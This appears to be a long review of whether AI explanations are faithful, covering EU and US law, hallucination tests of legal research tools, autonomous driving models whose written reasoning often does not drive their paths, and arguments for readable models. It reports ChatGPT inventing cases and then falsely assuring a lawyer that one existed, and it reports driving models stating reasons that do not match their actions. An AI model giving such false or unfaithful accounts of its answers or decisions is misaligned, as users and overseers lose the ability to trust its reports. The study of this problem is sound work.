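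The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and a complex calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The judges suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

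An unfaithful post hoc explanation would not satisfy this ruling, because it would not describe what the company applied. Even a standard method could produce such an explanation. In the lactate example, conditional SHAP gave half of the credit to a blood marker that the model did not use. A lender that used the method in the same way might wrongly tell an applicant that the model had used certain data. A statement of how different data would have changed the result would be easier to check, since an expert could change the applicant's income, for example, and run the model again. The expert would need the same version of the model, because the lender may have retrained it since the decision.

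CK herself could not run such a test. The Vienna court had appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With that list, CK could have checked whether the stated rule produced the scores. The CJEU did not give applicants a general right to such material. If a company says that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A judge or regulator can therefore discover a false explanation, but probably only if they appoint someone able to test the model.

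### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in credit assessment, policing and the courts. Article 13 requires developers to supply instructions and to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Prajescu and Confalonieri read the Act as favouring transparency by design over post hoc explanations. However, Article 13 does not prescribe a test of whether an explanation is faithful, so a developer could supply a heat map with clear instructions and appear to comply even if the map did not show what drove the output. The authorities that supervise the market are better able than a customer to detect this, because they can demand technical documentation and, in some circumstances, source code.

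Article 86 gives anyone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation that made the decision. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions made partly by a person. A bank that bought its model from another company may only be able to pass on the explanation built into the product, and may be unable to tell whether it is true. Courts could well read "meaningful" as the CJEU did in CK's case, and that reading would exclude false explanations.

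Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Article 13. For stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment and law enforcement, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

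It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Act's original general date was 2 August 2026, and the postponement of Chapter III does not necessarily delay Article 86, which is outside that chapter. But the right in Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Chapter III. A bank could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027. In the meantime, people can still use the GDPR for decisions made by software alone.

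### Whether a right to an explanation helps

Some legal scholars doubt that explanations of this kind serve the purposes for which the law requires people to give reasons. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four such purposes: improving decisions, letting others challenge them, respecting the autonomy of everyone involved, and strengthening the decision maker's authority. Much of this depends on the pressure that giving reasons puts on a human being. An official who has to write down reasons may think harder about the case, but a model's calculations do not improve because another program will describe its output. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations to the public serve only the last purpose well, and that this is dangerous because people may accept a decision after reading a persuasive but false account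 of it.

The danger is real, but the argument underrates how disclosure affects the people who build and buy the models. A lender that has to disclose its true reasons may hesitate to use a model that relies on something indefensible. The explanation also gave CK something to contest. These benefits depend on someone being able to detect false explanations. Otherwise, a lender can keep the indefensible model and disclose a harmless reason.

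American law requires creditors who refuse a loan to state the principal reasons, a rule Congress intended partly to discourage discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) quotes the official interpretation, which requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on applying the rule to complex algorithms, but the rule remains in force.

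A notice can leave out the most useful factors even when the model used every factor listed. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that ranks reasons by Shapley values, which Shanklin and colleagues examine. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments and recent credit inquiries add points independently.

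| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, because the Shapley calculation splits the 4 points between the other two factors. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, correcting it would help the applicant more than correcting either listed reason, but nothing would prompt the applicant to check it. Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that Shapley values are wrong for this purpose. A rule based on correcting one factor at a time can also fail, for instance when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing. Lenders therefore have to say which kind of faithfulness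 they mean and why it suits the notice.

### Linked citations in legal research tools

Companies that sell AI research tools to lawyers offer a different kind of transparency. These tools answer legal questions and link their statements to cases or statutes so that lawyers can check them. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its product. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

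Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They wrote 202 questions and publicly recorded their plan before running the tests. Some questions were ordinary research tasks, some concerned recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions, and some contained a false assumption that a good answer should correct. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it.

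| Tool | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 33% |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 43% |

The legal tools did better than GPT-4 but still hallucinated often. Practical Law's low hallucination rate makes it look more reliable than it was, because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent of the questions.

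LexisNexis replied that its promise covered the linked citations, not every statement in an answer. Thomson Reuters said its own tests, which used questions more like those of its customers, found about 90 per cent accuracy. Both replies are partly fair. The Stanford questions included deliberate traps, so the figures of 17 and 33 per cent do not estimate how often a typical user gets a bad answer. But Thomson Reuters' tests were internal, and a lawyer reading "hallucination-free" may not realise that it applies only to the links. In one answer, Lexis+ AI relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an abortion case that the US Supreme Court has overruled. A link to the case would work, but the answer was wrong about current law.

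The tests took place in 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then, so these rates should not be applied to current products. A cited source can still be real without supporting the answer. If lawyers follow the links, linked citations are more useful than most explanations because they let lawyers check the answer against the case. The links do not show how the model arrived at its answer.

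### The proposed evidence rule

In American federal courts, an expert witness may testify only if the testimony meets Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid this test by submitting a program's output without an expert. In August 2025, the committee that oversees the federal courts' rules published a draft Rule 707 for public comment. Under the draft, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the same standard, unless it comes from a simple scientific instrument. The draft still needs several approvals, so under the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

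The draft concerns the reliability of the output. A judge could admit an accurate model's result without any explanation, and an unfaithful heat map shown beside it would not necessarily keep the result out. The other side could challenge the heat map, but without an expert witness there may be nobody to question about how the developers tested it. But if a party offered the explanation itself as evidence, for example to prove why a car braked, the judge would have to consider whether the explanation method was reliable.

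The rule would not have helped Loomis. It would apply only in federal courts, and as the Wisconsin justices noted in his case, Wisconsin's own rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

### Harm from secrecy and harm from false explanations

Secret or unexplained systems have done documented harm. Rudin and colleagues cite people who received wrong COMPAS scores because of errors in their criminal records and had no way to correct the score after a decision. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities looked for fraud with a black box model that was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. The authorities then demanded money back from families they had wrongly accused. An explanation might have exposed the bias earlier, but nobody in these accounts was misled by a false explanation. Transparent systems can also contribute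 to harm. Rudin and colleagues mention one in which a data error led to the release of a dangerous man, who committed a murder while on bail.

Lawyers have relied on a language model's false account of its sources. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer asked ChatGPT for precedents and it invented several. When he asked whether one of them was real, it replied that the case existed and that he could find it in the main legal databases. He relied on that assurance, and the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. ChatGPT's reply concerned the source of its answer, not the calculation behind it, but like an explanation, it served to reassure the user that the answer had a sound basis.

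CK's case is closer to the problem of unfaithful explanations, because the company appears to have given her an account of its scoring that did not match what it had done. The account came after the refusal and so did not cause it, but it made the refusal harder to contest. Years later, she was still in court trying to get the real reasons.

She had reason to be suspicious because the explanation described good credit, although she had been refused for bad credit. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that in American law, a person usually has to present some sign of a mistake before the other side has to explain its decision. An applicant given a false but plausible reason, such as too many recent credit inquiries, would have no such sign. Such cases could therefore be common even if there are no court judgments about them.

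## Explanations in autonomous driving research and on the road

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides the software of a typical self-driving car into three parts. Perception finds lanes, signs and other road users in the sensor data. The planning and prediction part estimates where those road users will go and chooses a route, a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and an exact path. Control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

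The parts of the driving system pass on results that engineers can read, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". If the car brakes for no visible reason and the log shows a shadow labelled as a pedestrian, engineers know that perception failed. They may still not know why the shadow was mislabelled, because the detector is usually a neural network.

In an end-to-end system, a single network replaces separate modules for perception and planning, and sometimes control as well. Developers train it on camera images and the driving that followed. Between the image and the path, the network may compute only numbers, with no label for something like a shadow. Researchers have tried to make up for the lack of readable steps with attention maps and, increasingly, with verbal explanations.

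### From attention maps to sentences

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to predict the steering angle from road images. An attention layer weighted the regions of each image, which gave them a map of where the network might be looking. Since a region can have a high weight and no influence, they added a filter. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes its steps:

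1. Draw random points from the attention map.
2. Group the points into clusters and outline each cluster.
3. Mask one outlined region in the original image and run the network again.
4. Keep the region only if masking it affects the prediction.

This is a deletion test built into the explanation method. The filter removed about 60 per cent of the highlighted pixels, so most of what the unfiltered map highlighted for a passenger would have been areas that made little difference. The filtered map is better evidence, but it still has the usual limits of deletion tests and heat maps.

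Passengers may find a sentence easier to follow than an attention map. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, therefore added a second network that writes what the car is doing and why, for example that it is slowing down because the light is red. They trained the driving network first, froze it, and then trained the writing network. The sentence comes after the driving decision, so it can describe that decision, accurately or not, but cannot influence it.

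Kim and colleagues wanted more than a rationalisation, their word for a justification made up afterwards. In one version, the network that writes the explanations used the driving network's attention map. In another, they penalised it during training for attending to different regions from the driving network. Both versions tie the sentence to places in the image that may have influenced the driving, but not to the reason for it, because two networks can attend to the same junction while one responds to the traffic light and the other to the car in front. Kim and colleagues also left the causal filter for future work, and acknowledged that unfiltered regions may have no effect on the controller.

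To train the writing network, Kim and colleagues built BDD-X, a set of 6,984 dashboard videos containing over 77 hours of human driving. Annotators recruited online watched each video, imagined they were driving instructors, and wrote down what the driver did and why. The reasons in BDD-X are therefore onlookers' guesses about human drivers. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can currently obtain "a real ground truth" for what the controller was thinking.

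A later data set, SAX, uses commentary that drivers in London gave as they drove. According to *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023), it has 9.5 hours of driving and a vocabulary of only 34 words. The drivers at least knew their own reasons, or thought they did, but those reasons don't explain a network's decisions.

### How a false reason can get a high score

Researchers often grade such sentences by their overlap with the annotator's sentence. BLEU-4, a common score borrowed from machine translation, counts how many single words and runs of two, three and four words the two have in common. Suppose the annotator wrote "the car stops because the light is red" and the model writes "the car stops because the light is green". Seven of the model's eight words match, as do six of its seven pairs, five of its six triples and four of its five runs of four. BLEU-4 is the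 fourth root of the product:

(7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5)^(1/4) = 0.5^(1/4) ≈ 0.84

This is a high score on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the reason for it makes no sense. "It halts for a stop signal" is correct but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

Suppose the model writes exactly what the annotator wrote and scores 1. An engineer edits the video so that the light is green, and the car still stops. The engineer then restores the red light and erases the vehicle in front, and the car drives through the junction. The network was following the other vehicle. BLEU-4 could not have revealed this, because its calculation doesn't involve the steering or the brakes.

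Kim and colleagues' own check on BDD-X shows that a generic reason can score fairly well even when it was written for a different video. They used CIDEr, an overlap score that gives more weight to distinctive words. When two annotators of the same video had described the action in identical words, their reasons scored 201 against each other. A reason taken from a different video with the same action scored 137, about two thirds as much.

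People also rated the sentences for 250 clips. They accepted 66 per cent of the reasons from the version with the attention penalty and 64 per cent from a version with no link to the driving network's attention, a difference of five clips. The version that used the driving network's own attention map had the closest tie to the controller but the lowest score, 62 per cent. The judges could see only whether a reason suited the scene, so these figures measure plausibility.

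*DriveGPT4* (2023) presents a language model for "interpretable end-to-end autonomous driving" and reports its CIDEr, BLEU-4 and similar ROUGE-L scores on BDD-X. The paper calls these scores sufficient for evaluating the model's answers because they have a fixed format. The scores may be enough to check the wording, but calling the model interpretable makes a claim about its driving. BDD-X remains a benchmark in the field, according to *X-Blocks* (2026).

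The scores are not even a good way to tell which action a sentence describes. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested whether metrics could match different wordings of the same driving action and distinguish between different actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, BLEU averaged 0.66 and ROUGE-L 0.70 across English, Spanish and Chinese. A small classifier that compares meanings reached 0.95.

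### What 84 papers claimed and tested

Kuznietsov and colleagues searched three databases in September 2023 and selected 84 publications on explainable AI for driving. They included only papers motivated by a need for safer or more trustworthy technology, so nearly all of them start from the idea that explanations help with safety or trustworthiness.

Few of the papers tested this on people. The review's tables list seven with a user study. Three of these used inherently interpretable models, and four used a simpler model that imitates a black box. The tables list no user studies for runtime monitors or for "auxiliary explanations", the group that contains attention maps and the BDD-X work. Either the count is slightly too low or the review defines user studies strictly, because Kim and colleagues used human judges. The review also describes another paper in that group in which people found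 explanations based on objects more persuasive than those based on pixels. Even with a few additions, only about one paper in ten involved users.

Most of the others ran their systems on recorded driving or in simulation. Kuznietsov and colleagues call the evaluation of auxiliary explanations "usually cursory" and say the numbers are hard to interpret. They also complain that many papers on interpretable models never test the benefits that motivated them.

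The review applies a less strict standard to its own conclusions. It calls explainable AI fundamental to meeting the requirements for trustworthy driving, but bases this on lists of requirements rather than evidence that explanations have made a car safer. Its summary table credits runtime monitors with greatly improving "(perceived) safety", though by its own count none of the studies in that group had asked users. It ends by proposing SafeX, a framework that combines explanations with monitors but exists only as a design.

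Kuznietsov and colleagues found few generative models, and suggested that models combining sensing, control and language might one day generate explanations of their own decisions. Such models are now a large part of driving research, and several teams have checked whether the models' explanations are true.

### Models that write a reason and then a path

A vision-language-action model turns camera images into text and a path for the car. In many designs the text comes first, so it can influence the driving, unlike the sentences of 2018. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a prominent example, reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good outputs, ensures that the model's reasoning is "consistent with the executed driving behaviors".

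One way to test whether a model's written reasoning influences its driving plan is to change the reasoning and leave everything else alone. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several driving models on about 50,000 examples. The models received images and a short text with the car's speed, recent movements and navigation goal. When the researchers replaced the decision in a model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, its planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39 out of 100.

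The model did not need the reasoning. A version trained without it scored 92.58, and one trained without reasoning or images scored 92.92. But when the researchers removed the text about speed, movements and route, the score fell to 54.56. The models had apparently learned to continue what the car was already doing. When the researchers mirrored the car's recent sideways movement, a model that had been about to turn left planned a right turn but still gave correct reasons for turning left. Every output they inspected by hand contained a contradiction of this kind.

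A planning score can stay the same when the path changes, since two different paths may be equally good. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) measured changes in the path itself. They edited the reasoning written by four published models and calculated the average distance between the old and new paths. Because any change of wording can shift a path slightly, they subtracted the shift caused by merely paraphrasing the reasoning. For scale, they also measured the shift caused by blanking the cameras. The table gives the shifts in metres.

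| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

(AutoVLA and ORION drove scenes from one data set and the Alpamayo models scenes from another.)

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to wrong text. Giving ORION a different decision had no more effect than rewording its own. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to content, and changing its decision moved the end of its path by about 2.1 metres. However, deleting its reasoning had no more effect than paraphrasing it, so the path seldom depended on whether reasoning was present.

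Blanking the cameras is a convenient but odd yardstick, since nobody knows how far a changed reason should move a path compared with losing the camera images. The path that matches the false decision would be a better standard. A car travelling at 10 metres a second covers 30 metres in three seconds if it keeps its speed and 15 if it brakes steadily to a stop, so a car that followed a false "stop" would end up 15 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. Many of the edits concerned smaller manoeuvres, and the averages do not show how often a model followed the new text.

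There is also a reasonable defence of a model that ignores such edits. If the cameras show a pedestrian and somebody inserts "the road is clear", the car should brake anyway. The original sentence might still be a faithful report of what the network had detected, even though it did not cause the braking. But anyone who makes this defence gives up the claim that the car acts on its written reasoning, and still needs evidence that the text and the path come from the same representation of the scene.

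Manalu and colleagues tested a model's explanations by erasing the object given as the reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera image. The new reasoning never mentioned the missing object, which is a good sign that the text depends on the images. But the new path did not always follow the new reasoning. They give examples of this but don't report how often it happened.

They also checked whether the unedited text at least described the path. In 202 scenes, AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, and the path ended on that side in 187 of them. For Alpamayo-1.5, the path matched the text in 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. Some of the mismatches may come from the measure, because a slight move to the left on a road that bends right would still end on the right.

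AutoVLA's text and path agreed 93 per cent of the time, yet replacing its decision with one from another scene moved the path by only about a centimetre. Both probably followed the driving instruction that the model receives as input. If the instruction is to turn left, the model can write "left" and plan a left turn without either output depending on the other. Anyone who checked only for agreement would have rated the explanations highly.

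A driving model's stated actions often differ from its planned ones in unusual situations, where a passenger or an engineer would most want a reason. Wagner and colleagues collected a thousand scenarios with conditions such as road works, accidents and bad weather, and compared stated with planned actions in ten models. Depending on the model, the two disagreed in 50 to 97 per cent of scenarios under a strict rule that counted one mismatch among four steering and acceleration actions as disagreement. Between 50 and 77 per cent of individual actions matched. Alpamayo 2, which planned the best paths, matched on every action in only 14 per cent of scenarios.

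Other evidence is weaker than it may look. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.1) between how well 13 models answered questions about causes in a traffic scene and how accurately they planned. With only 13 models, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The same team also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory text in a single scene, and its path did not change. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites contrary evidence from an experiment in which Alpamayo-R1's path shifted 5.3 times as much when disturbed sensor data changed its stated reason as when the reason stayed the same. A large disturbance could easily change both the reason and the path, so this does not show that the reason determined the path, but it does suggest that a sudden change in the text could be a useful warning sign.

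### Attempts to connect the reason to the steering

Training a driving model to choose better paths does not reliably improve the reasoning it gives. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The paths often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The team then trained a model with an additional reward for reasoning that fits the scene, is coherent and matches the path. Its reasoning became more consistent, but they point out that a model could pass all these checks and still compute its path in a way the reasoning does not describe.

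Wagner and colleagues extracted the actions from the text and had a simple model of the car's motion carry them out, ignoring the path that the driving model had produced. Where the stated actions and the path had disagreed, the stated actions usually gave the better result. This arrangement makes the stated action the cause of the car's movement, but the stated reason may not be what led the network to write that action. If the text reads "slow down because the lane is closed", the car will slow down, but the network may have written "slow down" because of the brake lights ahead.

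Some developers are moving away from readable text. *LaST-VLA* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning can make planning worse in some scenarios, and its model does its intermediate reasoning in numbers instead. If that approach becomes standard, models will no longer produce written reasoning, and researchers will again have to explain the network from outside. Other developers keep the text and add checks. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), some systems flag or reject a path that contradicts the stated reason, but firm guarantees still come mainly from hand-written rules outside the model.

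### Comfort, trust and safe driving

Kim and colleagues gave three reasons for making driving models explainable: to win users' acceptance, to let them anticipate what the car will do, and to help user and car communicate preferences to each other. A plausible but false explanation can win acceptance, but an explanation has to be accurate about the car to serve the other two purposes.

In an early study, Koo and colleagues (2015) had 64 people drive a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Some heard what the car was doing ("car is braking"), some heard why ("obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, and people liked hearing only the reason best. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings about the experience, so a company that chose its messages by customer satisfaction would have rejected the safest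 option.

Passengers' opinions of an explanation also affect their opinions of the driving. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2025), Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people simulated rides with correct or faulty explanations. Faulty ones lowered comfort, satisfaction, willingness to rely on the car and confidence in its driving, although the car drove the same way. People could notice these faults because the explanations did not fit what they saw, so a false reason that fitted the scene would presumably not have lowered the ratings.

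For *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza and colleagues (2024) put 39 people in an immersive simulator and found that anxiety rose when detailed explanations revealed that the car had misidentified things around it. Such a warning is useful to someone who may have to take over, but a passenger in a driverless robotaxi can do little with it, and the company's engineers need it more.

The judges in the BDD-X study did not have to predict anything. To test directly whether explanations help passengers anticipate a car's actions, researchers could stop a ride at intervals and ask passengers what the car is about to do, with and without explanations of its earlier manoeuvres.

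### What road authorities ask for

Vehicle regulators mostly want records, arguments for safety and reports of incidents. UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The car must record when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry includes the time and, where appropriate, a reason from a fixed list, such as the driver overriding the system by steering. These reasons are codes for events and do not explain why the software braked.

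UN working groups have also drafted a wider regulation for automated driving. It would require manufacturers to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use.

In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must document their safety concept, submit to audits and tests, fit data recorders and report safety-relevant occurrences once the vehicles are in use. The transparency duty in Article 13 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars approved under EU vehicle law, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

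The United States does not require federal approval before a new car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards. Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and to include a written account of each crash. The agency can demand further data and order recalls.

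Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the Act provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. The government has planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

None of these rules requires the driving model to output explanations of its manoeuvres. Manufacturers have to explain their design and evidence to the authorities, but they can do that without an attention map or a generated rationale. A company that included such explanations in a safety case would be relying on them as evidence, and an auditor could fairly ask whether anyone had tested them.

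### The records from the Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent, which examined the taxi's camera video, sensor data and software logs to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the system had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and, as programmed for that case, tried to pull over. The system had also lost track of the woman, although one camera still had her legs in view. The video alone would have shown that the taxi dragged her, but to find out why, the engineers needed the logs of what the software had detected and how it had classified the collision. A purely end-to-end network may not have readable intermediate results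 like these.

A faithful explanation from the taxi would have been "pulling over after a side collision". It would have given the software's actual reason but misdescribed the collision, so comparing it with the video would have revealed the error. A text-generating network trained on onlookers' sentences might have produced "pulling over because there has been an accident". Most people would accept that as a sensible reason, but it would have given Exponent no useful information.

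People at Cruise wrote the account that mattered most in this case. The company's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting. The authorities could use the video to establish the omission.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, bases its main public case for safety on a comparison of its crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads. The comparison does not rely on explanations of why a car acted as it did. Critics do not need such explanations either to dispute the choice of roads, the human benchmark or the kinds of crash that count.

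## Three proposed standards for transparency claims

Some researchers want people to judge medical AI by its results, as Waymo asks them to judge its cars. Others want developers to use models that people can read. Still others want developers to keep explaining black-box models but test the explanations.

### Use models that people can read

Rudin wants developers to use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, because a post hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the black box in every case, people could use the explanation instead. Even if 90 per cent of the explanations are right, users cannot tell which ones are wrong.

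Rudin's main example is a short list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of these conditions:

- male and aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- more than three prior offences

On the Broward data, the list makes correct and incorrect predictions at about the same rates as COMPAS. To find such a list, CORELS minimises

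share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of adding a rule. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

A defendant can check this list in seconds, and a judge can see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. A short list is also less likely to contain clerical errors. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, a form with three entries has a 3 per cent chance of containing a mistake, compared with 23 per cent for a form with 26 entries, the most that the COMPAS violence score uses.

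Interpretability can also improve a model's accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1 per cent. But because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing these improved performance significantly.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

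Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. For tables with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure, the evidence largely supports this when the alternative is a black box of the kind common in 2018. One of the most accurate readable models is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up separate functions of one or two inputs:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(heart rate) + f₃(lactate, blood pressure) + …

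Users can see each function as a curve or a coloured grid. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared readable models with boosted trees, a standard black box that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Across 40 data sets, 16 of them artificial, Krishnamoorthy's own readable model had an average area under the curve within 1.4 points of that of the tuned boosted trees, with 14 to 28 times fewer parts to read. The EBM was slightly more accurate than Krishnamoorthy's model but much larger.

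Newer black boxes have widened the gap. *TabAbax* (2026) includes the October 2026 results of TabArena, a benchmark with 51 data sets. The table shows how far, on average, some of the models fell short of the best model for each data set.

| Model | Readable? | Average gap to the best |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2, a neural network trained in advance for tables | No | 3.3% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | No | 17.1% |
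| EBM | Yes, as charts | 20.6% |
| Random forest | No | 22.7% |
| Linear model | Yes, if it has few inputs | 33.8% |

These gaps are relative: as a rough illustration, if an EBM got 100 predictions wrong, a gap of 20.6 per cent would mean the best model got about 80 wrong. The EBM still beat the random forest, the type of black box that Zhang used to screen for cognitive impairment in Nanjing. The benchmark uses fixed data sets, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the kind of data cleaning that helped in New York.

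Rudin suggests two laws. The first would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. If courts read "equally well" strictly, the ban would often not apply to the latest networks. The second would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The second law looks more useful now, because a hospital or court could decide whether the difference in accuracy justifies using the black box.

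The comparison is only fair if developers try more than one readable model. On one data set in *XNNTab* (2025), boosted trees had a macro-F1 of 0.974, a decision tree 0.932 and logistic regression 0.358. A developer who tried only logistic regression might conclude that a black box was essential. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, gradually increasing complexity and measuring the improvement at each step. This takes effort. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 data sets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train.

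There is less evidence about images, where a single pixel has no meaning that a rule could use. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains there, but argues that developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Rudin and others designed a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. That is a small loss, but results on bird photographs are weak evidence about X-rays. The network also relies on deep learning to compute which parts count as similar, and nobody can read that step.

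### How people misread readable models

A readable model shows its own calculation, which people may mistake for a fact about the world. In the hospital from the lactate example, the second blood marker is high exactly when lactate is high. Counting a high result as 1 and a normal one as 0, these three models give every patient in the data the same risk:

- risk = 10 + 30 × lactate
- risk = 10 + 15 × lactate + 15 × marker
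- risk = 10 + 30 × marker

A doctor who saw only the last formula might conclude that lactate is harmless. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) studies this problem in additive models such as EBMs, which can show users different patterns even when they are about equally accurate. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), additive models are highly interpretable only if they are simple enough, and even fairly simple ones are hard to interpret when they choose among several classes.

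People can also understand a model and still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see a simple model's formula predicted its output better, but those who could see a model's internals were worse at correcting its large errors on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

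Supporters of readable models can reply that a formula cannot be an inaccurate description of the model. If the hospital installs the last of the three formulas, anyone can see that a laboratory error in the marker will move the predicted risk by 30 points. This is an advantage over a SHAP chart, and it justifies the claim that people can read the model. The claim that clinicians will catch the model's errors still needs a study with clinicians.

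### Keep the explanations but test them

Other researchers accept black boxes and want developers to test the explanations. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* sorts its 14 items into four groups:

- Purpose: what the explanation is for (item 1).
- Clinical attributes: whether clinicians find it relevant, reasonable and useful for deciding what to do, each on a four-point scale (items 2 to 4).
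- Decision attributes: correctness, confidence, consistency, robustness and causal validity (items 5 to 9).
- Model attributes: links to the patient's history, bias, troubleshooting, interpretation and limitations (items 10 to 14).

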